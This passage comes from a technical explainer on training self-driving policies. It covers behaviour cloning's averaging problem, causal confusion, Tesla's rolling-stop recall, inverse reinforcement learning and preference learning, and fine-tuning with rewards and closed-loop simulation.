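This is smallest at x = 0, so the policy drives straight into the obstacle. Its loss there is 2.25, compared with 4.5 for passing on either side, as every driver did. More recordings would only make the estimate of the average more precise. If 70% of the drivers go left, the policy aims 0.6 metres to the left, and a car 1.8 metres wide still hits the obstacle.

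Speeds average in the same way. If half the drivers wait behind a parked van and half pull out at 6 metres per second, the policy pulls out at 3. Absolute error, which Codevilla and colleagues used, is less harmful because it favours the majority's choice. But when drivers are evenly split, every position between the two paths has the same average error, including those that cause a collision.

Developers can remove some of the ambiguity with an extra input. Codevilla and colleagues gave their network a route command that specified which turn to take at a junction, so it did not average left and right. But a route command does not specify which side of a mattress in the road to pass.

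The more general solution is a policy that outputs a probability distribution over paths. A simple one for this example is

    p(x) = w · N(x; −1.5, s²) + (1 − w) · N(x; 1.5, s²)

N(x; m, s²) is a bell curve centred on m with spread s, and w is the share of drivers who went left. Training adjusts the curves to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. With an even split and s = 0.3 metres, a path through the middle of the obstacle is about 130,000 times less likely under the policy than a path 1.5 metres to either side. The car then takes the most probable path or draws one at random. It must not take the mean, which is still zero, the middle of the obstacle.

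Other designs also avoid blending paths. The planners Hydra-MDP and SparseDriveV2, described in *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), score a fixed set of candidate paths. Diffusion policies also settle on a single path. In each case the car should also keep to its choice, because a car that chose again ten times a second could waver between left and right until it reached the obstacle.

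A distribution represents what drivers did, but not why. Perhaps the drivers who waited behind the van could see an oncoming cyclist, and those who pulled out could see that the road was clear. If the camera's view was blocked in both cases, the policy has learned only that drivers pull out half the time. It will then pull out half the time whether or not a cyclist is coming.

### What the demonstrator knew

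When a recording doesn't show why a car braked, training favours anything else in the data that predicts the braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard in the brake-light example as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. Information that the driver had but the recording lacks can therefore produce causal confusion as well as plain mistakes.

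*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured in simulation how much a driving model suffers when it imitates an expert that knows more than it does. In CARLA, researchers usually train a "student" network to imitate an "expert" program that reads the state of the world directly from the simulator. The standard expert, PDM-Lite, reacts to road users the student cannot see. It also knows everyone's exact speed, so it can drive safely through gaps that a student would misjudge. This calls into question the long-held assumption that a better expert makes a better student.

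Nguyen and colleagues kept the student and the amount of data the same and changed the expert:

- It ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and allows for weather and time of day.
- It drives no faster than the speed limit or the surrounding traffic, whichever is slower, because the student often cannot see a speed sign.
- It brakes for visible hazards nearby, even if their exact speeds imply no collision.
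- It slows down at night and in heavy rain.
- It leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when turning across their path.

The student had been steering straight for the next point on its route, even when that point lay in another lane or inside an obstacle. They then changed how the student's network takes in this point and gave it three route points instead of one. The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 of about 150 metres.

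| Version (each adds to the one above) | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of the changed expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| New handling of the route point | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data and sensors, larger network | 62 | 95.2 |
| *The changed expert itself* | *73* | *96.8* |

The changed expert drove about as well as the original, so the student's first gain came from demonstrations that were easier to imitate. The gain was large on the long routes and small on the short ones.

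The final scores should be treated with some caution. In a town left out of its training data, the student scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted version of the measure, against 14.7 when its training included that town. The original expert scored 58.5 there. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that Bench2Drive's controller often replaces the network's steering with steering towards the next route point. On a ten-route subset, a program that ignored its sensors and followed the route at 5 metres per second scored 48.6, close to the 53.4 of UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model. Without the controller's replacement steering, UniAD fell to 19.8, while another model, VAD, barely changed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not run this test on Nguyen and colleagues' student.

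Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. An engineer can stop a program from reading a hidden pedestrian's position, but cannot stop a human driver from noticing feet under a parked van. Developers could add sensors or discard recordings in which nothing visible explains the driver's action, though discarding recordings might also remove examples of hazards that the perception software failed to recognise.

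### Stop signs and good drivers

A policy that has perfect information and imitates drivers perfectly will still copy what they do wrong. Tesla's version 12 rolled through a stop sign during Musk's livestreamed demonstration in 2023. Kothari reported that Ashok Elluswamy, citing Tesla's data, said then that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck reported that Musk put the share of complete stops at barely 5% in the same livestream. The figure depends on how Tesla counts stops, because a car creeping at walking pace may seem stopped to its driver.

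Full stops, which the law requires, are scarce at either rate. To collect 10,000 of them, Tesla would need recordings of 2 million stop-sign approaches if drivers stop fully 0.5% of the time, or 200,000 if they do so 5% of the time. A policy trained on an unfiltered sample would learn to roll through stop signs.

Tesla filtered its sample for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do. This should remove tailgating and harsh braking, but passengers rarely mark a driver down for rolling slowly and smoothly through an empty junction. Choosing good drivers doesn't remove the habits that good and bad drivers share. That fits Musk's remark that Tesla trained full stops separately.

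Written rules can encode the same habit. In October 2020, Tesla released software with a deliberate "rolling stop" feature, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes in detail. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator, and Tesla submitted the report.) The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour, or 9 km/h, if seven conditions held:

1. The driver had enabled the feature.
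2. The junction was an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 vehicles, and disabled the feature with a software update. In its notice to owners, Tesla said it issued the recall "proactively".

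The rule was as illegal as the habit, but regulators could read its seven conditions, and Tesla could switch it off. The learned version had no list of conditions to inspect or delete, so Tesla had to retrain the behaviour and then check that it had changed. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into traffic-law violations by Tesla's system, including at red lights (see the section on the road record).

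### Law or local custom

The case for following custom over the letter of the law starts with the law's purpose. A stop sign exists to prevent collisions, and a full stop at an empty junction with a clear view prevents none. A car moving at 5.6 mph that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs only about 2 metres to stop. Road users also rely on what others normally do. If almost everyone rolls through, a driver behind an automated car may not expect it to stop completely and may hit it. On a motorway where traffic flows faster than the limit, a car that obeys the limit forces everyone else to overtake. A car that followed some laws to the letter would even block the road, as when it would have to cross an unbroken centre line to pass a parked van.

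The case for following the law is that the software may miss a pedestrian. Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop required that the software detect no pedestrian, which doesn't guarantee that there is none. A full stop gives the sensors another second or so to find a child behind a hedge, and it helps most when the software has wrongly judged the junction empty. A blind spot in Tesla's software could also have affected tens of thousands of cars, whereas one driver's habit affects only one. A tester can check that a car's speed reached zero, but what custom permits is unwritten and varies from town to town. Pedestrians also have some say in the law, through the people they elect, but none in how drivers habitually treat stop signs. Legislators can relax a law that is too strict. Several US states already allow cyclists to make rolling stops, according to Green Car Reports, which knew of no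 such permission for cars and pointed out that cars are much more dangerous to pedestrians.

The rolling-stop record is little help in deciding between them. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature in its 15 months of use, but human drivers were supervising, and the report does not give the number of rolling stops.

Breaking a traffic law is easier to justify when obeying it would create a danger or block the road than when breaking it only saves a few seconds. Crossing the line to pass the van is the first kind of case, and a ranked rulebook like nuTonomy's can permit it explicitly, in a rule that regulators can read and, if they disagree, reject. The rolling stop looks much more like a convenience, unless someone can show that full stops cause enough rear-end collisions to matter. Speeding with the flow of traffic is harder to judge, because it may reduce the number of conflicts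 while making any crash worse. A policy trained only on recordings cannot tell necessary exceptions from bad habits, because both appear in the data only as things that drivers do.

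## Inferring what drivers prefer from what they do

Drivers with the same aim do different things on different roads. If developers could infer that aim from recordings of the drivers, a car might pursue it in places where no driver had shown what to do.

In the puddle example from Tesla's case against written rules, the car can drive through the water or go round it by briefly entering the oncoming lane. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, explains that the choice depends on whether another car is coming, and that an empty lane isn't enough if the driver can't see far along it.

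Behaviour cloning copies drivers' actions. If most recorded drivers steered left round such puddles, the policy learns to steer left. Nothing in the cloning objective stops it from starting to steer left even when the puddle is on a bridge with a concrete barrier between the two directions. A developer could instead estimate how much drivers dislike deep water, delay and collisions, and give those estimates to a planner. On the bridge, the planner would find that every path to the left hits the barrier, and would compare driving through the puddle quickly with driving through it slowly.

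An inferred aim may still apply in situations that weren't recorded, because a new road changes the results of the car's actions more than it changes how good or bad those results are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they present this as a presupposition of their field, not a finding. The planner also has to predict the results of the car's actions correctly, so even a perfect estimate of drivers' aims won't help if the car mistakes a puddle for dry road.

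### From two minutes of driving to a reward

Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. Their method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, requires only a list of features that might matter, such as which lane the car is in or whether it has just hit something. Each feature f has a value between 0 and 1 in every situation s, and the reward is a weighted sum:

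    R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_k f_k(s)

The weights w are unknown. The method searches for them as follows:

1. Add up how much of each feature the demonstrator's driving contains, counting later moments slightly less than earlier ones.
2. Pick any policy and compute the same totals for it.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
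4. If that margin is very small, stop.
5. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights by reinforcement learning in a simulator, compute its totals, and go back to step 3.

Total reward is the sum of the feature totals, each multiplied by its weight. A policy whose totals nearly match the demonstrator's therefore earns nearly the same reward, whatever the true weights are. If no single policy matches closely enough, the method can mix several.

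Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are enough:

    demonstrations ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε the tolerated shortfall in average reward per step, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. For 15 features, a shortfall of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this gives about 19,000 demonstrations. Doubling the features to 30 raises the number to about 43,000, whereas each extra factor in the count of driving situations multiplied the total by five. Inferring a reward is mathematically attractive because the data needed grow with the number of things drivers care about rather than the number of situations.

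In practice the method needed far less. Abbeel and Ng built a simulated highway on which the car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and after 30 rounds of the method they picked a policy for each style by inspection. Each policy recognisably imitated its style. The table gives some of the weights for four of the styles.

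| Demonstrated style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Keep to the middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

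The method inferred a positive reward for collisions from the driver who hit other cars on purpose, because it recovers whatever the demonstrator pursued, good or bad. The third row shows a subtler fault. That driver left the road only to avoid other cars, but spent 29% of the time off it, and the method gave driving off the road on the right a small reward of its own, as if it were a goal rather than a way to avoid cars. Abbeel and Ng claim only that the resulting policy performs about as well as the demonstrator, not that the weights are the true ones.

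### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Many sets of weights can explain the same driving. If every weight is zero, all paths are equally good, so whatever the driver did was optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call the recovery of exact weights an ill-posed problem. They look instead for a probability distribution over paths. Among all the distributions that match the drivers' average feature totals, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing else. For a road network in which each turn has a predictable result, this gives

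    P(path) = exp( R(path) ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the available paths. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Training compares the features of the drivers' paths with those of the paths the model expects, and adjusts the weights until the two agree. All-zero weights no longer fit, unless the drivers really did choose at random. The formula also allows for mistakes, because a poor path is improbable but not impossible.

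Ziebart and colleagues tried this on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and destination of each.

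| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Earlier margin-based method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The model's penalties can also be expressed as seconds of motorway driving, with each additional road segment adding 1.4 seconds on top of the penalties for its length and turns. Because the features describe any street, the model can rate streets that appear in no training trip, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues claim in a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, that such a model generalises to unseen situations. However, the model improved only modestly on simply assuming that drivers want to arrive quickly, and choosing a route is much easier than choosing a path past a cyclist.

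Inverse reinforcement learning has since controlled a real car. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh and Howington (2022) report fully autonomous driving in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, where the car encountered vehicles cutting in, abrupt braking by the car in front and hotel pick-up zones.

### The puddle in numbers

Suppose recordings show many drivers reaching a puddle with the oncoming lane empty, and 88% of them go round it. With only two paths, Z cancels out and the maximum-entropy formula gives

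    R(detour) − R(puddle) = ln( 0.88 / 0.12 ) ≈ 2

A planner that always takes the path with the higher reward will go round every time, unlike the drivers.

The number 2 is p − q, where p is the cost of driving through the puddle and q is the cost of using the empty oncoming lane. Drivers may hardly mind the oncoming lane (p = 2, q = 0), or they may hate both options (p = 12, q = 10). The recordings fit both cases equally well. But if the car could also stop, at a cost of 5, the planner would go round the puddle in the first case and stop in the second.

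If there is an oncoming car, pulling out in front of it adds a cost c to the detour. The difference becomes 2 − c, and the predicted share of drivers taking the detour is 1/(1 + exp(c − 2)).

| c | Predicted share taking the detour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.03% |

Every row fits the original recordings perfectly, because no car was coming in any of them. More recordings of empty lanes would make the estimate of 2 more precise but provide no information about c. A training method that favours small weights would tend to leave c at zero, and the planner would then pull out in front of the oncoming car.

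The penalty for an oncoming car, c, can be estimated from recordings that don't involve puddles. Suppose that drivers behind parked vans pull out 98% of the time when the lane is empty and 5% of the time when a car is coming. The log-odds fall from 3.9 to −2.9, so c is about 6.8. If the same penalty applies at a puddle, the model predicts that fewer than 1% of drivers will pull out there when a car is coming. The model can make this sensible prediction about an unrecorded combination only because the recordings include puddles and oncoming cars separately, and because the penalties add up in the same way at vans and puddles. An oncoming car 40 metres away also needs a different penalty from one 200 metres away.

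The recordings are even less help with outcomes that drivers always avoid. If no driver ever pulls out in front of a close oncoming car, any sufficiently large c fits the recordings. Such a value is enough to keep the car in its lane, but it doesn't help the car choose between two collisions, as it had to in one of nuTonomy's experiments, because nobody has recorded enough drivers making that choice.

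The estimate can also be wrong if the features leave out how far the driver could see. Suppose that 80% of the puddles lay on straight roads, where 95% of drivers went around them, and 20% lay near bends, where only 60% did. The overall share is again 88%, which gives an estimate of 2, but the correct values are 2.9 on straight roads and 0.4 near bends. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) builds on this idea by assuming that each driver always chooses the best path, and that the choices look random only because an observer can't see everything that affects the reward. On this view, the 12% who drove through the puddle may have made no mistake. Maximum-entropy inference is a special case of this model.

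### Asking people to compare

A developer who has no recordings of a puddle with an oncoming car can show people two simulated paths and ask which is better. The usual model of their answers is

    P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( R(B) − R(A) ) )

The puddle formula also applies when people say which of two paths they prefer instead of driving one. If 88% of people prefer path A to path B, path A's reward is about 2 higher. The advantage is that nobody has to drive either path, so the question can involve an oncoming lorry or a child. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out that people find it difficult to demonstrate some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones, and to put a number on how good a path is.

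Each comparison carries little information, so the developer's choice of comparisons matters. Asking people to choose between waiting and a head-on crash, for example, teaches almost nothing if everyone prefers waiting. Sadigh and colleagues start with all the possible weights and choose each question so that the answer is expected to rule out as many as possible. Ideally, every answer would be reliable and remove half of the remaining weights, so ten answers would leave about a thousandth of them. In a simulated driving task, their method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct questions this way. They then tried it with real users.

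Ratings provide more detail than comparisons. For Waymo's public data set of rare scenes, such as flooded roads, Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to judge possible paths at the moment the car had to make a decision. A motion model generated up to 64 paths, software cut these down, usually to fewer than 12, and raters selected three, including at least one good one. Each path started with 10 points. It lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults.

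In the puddle example, if the centre line is unbroken, a rater might take 2 points from the detour for legality and 2 from the other path for safety, leaving both at 8. The rubric gives the two faults equal weight because someone at Waymo decided it should. Raters judge each path, but the main trade-offs between kinds of fault are again written by hand.

The data set scores a new policy by how close its path is to a rated one. At 3 seconds, and at speeds above 11 metres per second, a path within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of a rated path gets that path's full score. Beyond those limits the score falls exponentially, so a path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 gets 6.3 for that moment. The final score combines the results at 3 and 5 seconds and never drops below 4, so it can rank reasonable policies but can't distinguish a clumsy path from one that leads into an oncoming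 car.

Developers can also train on these ratings. Poutine, whose training used the rating score as a reward, scored 7.99, the highest of the models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. AutoVLA, whose training rewarded closeness to the recorded path, scored 7.56. The two also had different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

### Preferences without people

People are slow to rank traffic simulations that contain many road users. For *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) asked five people to rank 500 pairs of simulations by realism. They took an average of 0.7 seconds for a pair with one road user and 42 seconds for a pair with 80. At those speeds, one person would have needed about 633 days to make all the comparisons in the paper's main experiment.

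They generated the comparisons automatically instead. A small network with a million adjustable values first learned to imitate recorded traffic. It then produced 64 simulations of each recorded scene, and software measured how far each one was from what really happened. The 16 closest became the "preferred" examples and the 16 farthest the "unpreferred" ones. Further training made the preferred simulations more likely and the unpreferred ones less likely.

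The distance used five features with hand-chosen weights: 10 for collisions, 5 for distance to the road edge, 2 for clearance from other road users, and 1 each for control effort and speed. A standard realism score rose from 0.721 to 0.739. Most of the improvement was in keeping to the map, where the score rose from 0.815 to 0.867. With collisions as the only feature, the overall score reached 0.724, but with speed alone it fell below the original 0.721, to 0.710. Too few comparisons also made the model worse, which Tian and Goel attribute to over-optimising an incomplete signal.

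The gain is real but is weak evidence about human preferences. The realism score uses the same traffic features as the ranking, and the model was tested on simulating other road users, not on driving on a road. In his slides, Vanhoucke illustrates the method with a model that passes too close to a pedestrian before this training and yields afterwards. One slide shows a user ranking the model's outputs, but the published method uses no human rankings. In that method, "preferred" means only "closer to what happened", so if the recorded driver was among the 12% who drove through the puddle, it would probably rank the detours as worse.

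### Do human data contain human values?

Teslarati reported Elluswamy's claim that a system trained on human data learns to value what humans value. In another passage of his post, which the blogger qwagrox reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he claims only that such values are easier to learn from data than to write down. The difficulty of choosing weights by hand supports this weaker claim, but the stronger one faces several objections.

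Drivers may avoid the puddle because they fear losing grip, suspect a hidden pothole or want a clean car. These motives lead to the same detour on an ordinary road but to different behaviour elsewhere. If the detour were blocked, a driver worried about grip would slow down, while one worried about a pothole might stop. Abbeel and Ng's result partly addresses this problem, because a car that matches the drivers' feature totals performs as well as they do even if it has inferred the wrong motive. But the guarantee applies to the environment in which the drivers gave their demonstrations, and the purpose of inferring a reward was to help the car drive in other environments.

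A network that produces actions directly, as Tesla's does, may not contain anything like a motive. qwagrox suggests that it could learn to steer round large, dark, reflective patches and would then do the same for a sheet of black plastic. Elluswamy says that Tesla counters such causal confusion with carefully selected data and tests of the network's scene understanding. Those tests may show that the network recognises water, but they don't show how much weight it gives to avoiding splashing someone.

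Inference also treats mistakes as preferences when enough drivers make them. If drivers regularly underestimate how fast oncoming motorcycles approach, they will appear willing to take risks. The maximum-entropy formula allows for occasional slips, but it can't distinguish an error that most people share from a preference. Similarly, if drivers habitually roll through stop signs, the inferred reward will place value on the seconds saved. Developers can respond by choosing whose driving to use and by asking people to judge behaviour that they would not defend on reflection. A driver who rolls through stop signs may still rate a full stop more highly.

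What people do and what they approve of may differ. In Waymo's data, average error is only loosely related to rating scores, but this is weak evidence of such a difference, because a path can lie far from the recorded one and still be good. The formula can also hide disagreement among raters. If half of them strongly favour the detour and half strongly favour driving through the puddle, it gives a reward difference of zero, the same as if none of them had a preference.

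Pedestrians have the strongest complaint, because a driver who goes through the puddle stays dry and soaks anyone standing on the pavement beside it. We can infer from recordings how much drivers mind soaking pedestrians, but not how much pedestrians mind being soaked. The detour raises the same problem for an oncoming cyclist. Drivers do care about other people, and the law isn't their only reason to brake for pedestrians, but the preferences inferred from their driving give people outside the car only as much weight as drivers choose to give them.

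Comparisons could include those people's preferences, since a developer can put the same question to cyclists and pedestrians as to drivers. Combining the answers is harder, because an inferred reward depends on how consistently people answer as well as on how much they care. If a group has the same preferences as the drivers at the puddle but answers a fifth of the questions at random, its 88% drops to about 80% and its reward difference from 2 to 1.4. Averaging the rewards would then give hasty people less influence than careful ones, even though both have the same preferences.

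Someone therefore has to decide whom to ask and how much weight to give each group. Written rules involve the same decision, and nuTonomy's researchers wanted public regulation to settle it. A reward with named features could go through a similar process, because a regulator can read how many seconds of delay it trades for a metre of clearance from a cyclist. If the values exist only inside a driving network, a regulator would have to infer them from how the car drives.

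## Training beyond demonstrations and checking the result on board

Developers now combine imitation with preferences they can state directly, such as avoiding collisions. Imitation supplies the many preferences that are hard to write down. Developers also train policies on the policies' own mistakes, on paths that fail, and in simulated traffic without any human driving. Some companies add a check in the vehicle that can reject a path before the car follows it. Each addition addresses a different fault and requires something more from the developer.

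| Addition | Fault it addresses | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for keeping clear of others and staying on the road | Cloning scores an error by its size, however dangerous it is | A reward that omits nothing important |
| Training on the policy's own simulated drives | Small errors carry the car where no demonstrator went | A recording or a teacher that shows the way back |
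| Examples of failed paths | Recordings of good drivers contain almost no crashes | A test that separates failures from acceptable paths |
| Self-play | The fleet never recorded the situation | A simulator that contains it |
| An onboard check | Some mistakes survive training | Accurate perception and limits to check against |

### Imitation with a reward for safety

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning at Waymo. They believed they were the first to do so with a large amount of real human driving. Their policy is trained to achieve

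    maximum of  E[ Σ γᵗ R ]  +  λ × E[ log π(a|s) ]

The first term is the total reward R that the policy collects in simulation, with γ = 0.92 making later rewards count for less. The second term, for cloning, grows with the probability that the policy gives to the driver's action a in each recorded situation s. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover, and only the reward guides it elsewhere.

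The reward was deliberately simple:

    R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(e − 1, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is how far the car is inside the edge of the road, which is negative if the car has left the road. The clip function keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car that passes a parked van with a gap of 40 centimetres gets −0.6, and one that passes with a gap of a metre or more gets 0. The reward has no term for traffic law, comfort or progress, so a car standing still in a safe place gets the highest possible reward. Lu and colleagues relied on imitation to teach the car everything else.

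They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the hard ones, they trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled examples to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the segment again in simulation. They then ranked 4 million other segments by this prediction and built test sets from the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%. A segment counted as a failure if the car touched anything or left the road.

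The table gives the results for policies trained on the hardest 10%, which worked best for every method. Closed-loop imitation trains the policy in simulation so that its drives resemble the recorded ones.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
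| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's headline 38% reduction in failures on the hardest segments is a fall from 4.21% to 2.59%, or roughly 20 fewer failures per run on a test set of about 1,200 segments. Against plain cloning, the reduction is 55%. On all segments, the combined method failed slightly more often than closed-loop imitation, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. It also drove a shorter distance, and part of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. In a smaller experiment, adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large loss of safety.

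Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures from each method by hand and found that the two methods failed in different ways. Closed-loop imitation clipped something in 16 cases and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined method. In one scene, the imitation policy hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined policy left enough room. But in 15 of the combined method's failures, another vehicle hit the car because that vehicle was replaying a recording and could not react, so some of these collisions would probably not have happened on a real road.

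The experiment also bears on Liu and Feng's proposal to train only on critical data. When trained on only the hardest 1% of the data, cloning failed on 6.85% of all segments, nearly twice as many as when it trained on the hardest 10%. An imitation policy apparently needs a good deal of ordinary driving in its training data.

The same combination is still in use. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on a driving competition entry, describes a policy trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes in three dimensions and renders what the car's cameras would see. A penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from what it had learned by imitation. The report also describes an incomplete score. Candidate paths earned points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and resembling human driving, but the labels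 did not include the state of traffic lights, so the planner can drive through a red light.

### Fine-tuning on the policy's own drives

A developer can also train in closed loop without writing a reward. DAgger does this by asking an expert what to do in the positions the policy reaches, which is expensive with human drivers. More recent methods use the original recording in place of the expert. But a recording is a useful guide only if the policy stays near it. If the human turned left at a junction and the policy goes straight on, steering back towards the recorded path may be the worst thing to do.

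Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, handle this by steering the policy's choices during training. At each step, their method, CAT-K, carries out whichever of the policy's K most likely actions ends closest to the recording. It then trains the policy to choose the action that would bring it back to the recorded path. With K = 1, the policy's most likely action is always carried out, and with K equal to the number of possible actions, the policy follows the recording. Values in between produce the policy's own errors but keep them small enough to correct. In simulation, this reduced a planning policy's collisions by 25.7% and its off-road driving by 33.9%.

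CAT-K needs a fixed list of actions and a simulator whose response to each one is exactly predictable. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, adapted it at Nvidia for a policy that drives from camera images:

1. The policy proposes 64 paths, and the simulator follows the one closest to the recorded drive over the next two seconds.
2. If even that path is more than 3 metres away on average, the method blends it gradually into the recorded one.
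3. The resulting drive, with the camera images rendered along it, becomes a new demonstration.
4. The policy trains on these demonstrations by ordinary cloning.

The policy had already learned from 20,000 hours of human driving. The new demonstrations came from 8,251 reconstructed scenes, with three 20-second drives in each, or about 138 hours in total. The test used 920 other scenes in AlpaSim.

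| Training | Kilometres between incidents | Drives with an at-fault collision | Drives leaving the marked lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.44 | 5.3% | 28% |
| More cloning on real recordings | 0.42 | 6.3% | 28% |
| Human drives rendered in the simulator | 0.50 | 4.6% | 26% |
| Own drives, without guidance from recordings | 0.48 | 5.8% | 25% |
| Own drives, guided by recordings | 0.63 | 2.4% | 21% |

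More cloning did not help, as one would expect if the problem was positions missing from the recordings. Training on the policy's own drives without guidance helped little, presumably because the policy was learning to repeat its own mistakes. With guidance, collisions fell by 54%. A second round of fine-tuning lengthened the distance between incidents to 0.66 kilometres but raised the collision rate to 4.2%, so the combined score can improve even when collisions become more frequent.

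All these results come from simulation, in which the other traffic replayed its recorded movements. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues also tested how much of the gain depended on AlpaSim's graphics. On 75 scenes rebuilt by the usual technique, fine-tuning raised the distance between incidents from 0.28 to 0.75 kilometres. When a different technique rendered the same scenes, the distance rose only from 0.33 to 0.58 kilometres. Some of the improvement evidently came from adapting to the simulator, and a real road differs more from either rendering than the two renderings differ from each other.

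Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, let the policy drift freely and train it to rejoin the recorded path from wherever it ends up. They found that if a later error can travel back through the network and change an earlier prediction, training may adjust that prediction so that the car arrives somewhere easier to predict from. The policy then hasn't learned to recover, and it works best only at the replanning interval used in training. They therefore stop the error signal at each new position.

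Their results show that drift makes a policy leave the road more often. On nuScenes, a policy with ordinary training left the road in 1.0% of cases when it followed a single six-second plan to the end, and in 5.7% when it replanned every half second from positions it had reached itself. With replanning, the new training cut off-road cases by 67% and collisions by 22%. On two other data sets, collisions fell by 35% and 17%. When the policy followed one plan to the end, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same collision rate. Again, the surrounding traffic was recorded and did not react.

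A recording shows only one way to drive, which may no longer be a good one when the car is a few metres off the recorded path. *OPTED* (2026) makes this criticism of RoaD's recovery paths, which it describes as often suboptimal or unsafe. OPTED replaces the recording with a teacher that needs no rendered images and lets the policy drive without constraint. With the same training budget, it did better in AlpaSim than the paper's own version of RoaD.

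### Learning from paths that fail

A safe plan and one that causes a collision can have the same squared error. Suppose a driver brakes hard and stops 1.5 metres behind the car in front. A planned path that stops 2 metres short of the driver's position has a squared error of 4, and so does one that stops 2 metres past it, which would hit the other car. *DriveDPO* (2025) uses emergency braking to make this point, and adds that in overtaking, even a small departure from the human path can cause a collision while barely increasing the loss.

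ChauffeurNet's collision loss penalises overlap with other road users. More recent methods choose their examples of bad driving more carefully. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes BeyondDrive, which learns from failed as well as successful driving because two paths can have nearly identical imitation losses even when one is recoverable and the other ends in a crash. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) describes how to find such pairs. For each recorded scene, it searches 16,000 predefined paths for ones that stay close to the driver's but fail when simulated against the recorded traffic. The search found at least one for 85.8% of the training examples. Training then penalises the policy for coming near a failed path. The penalty zone is smaller when the failed path lies close to the human one, because a large zone would push the policy off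 the human path too.

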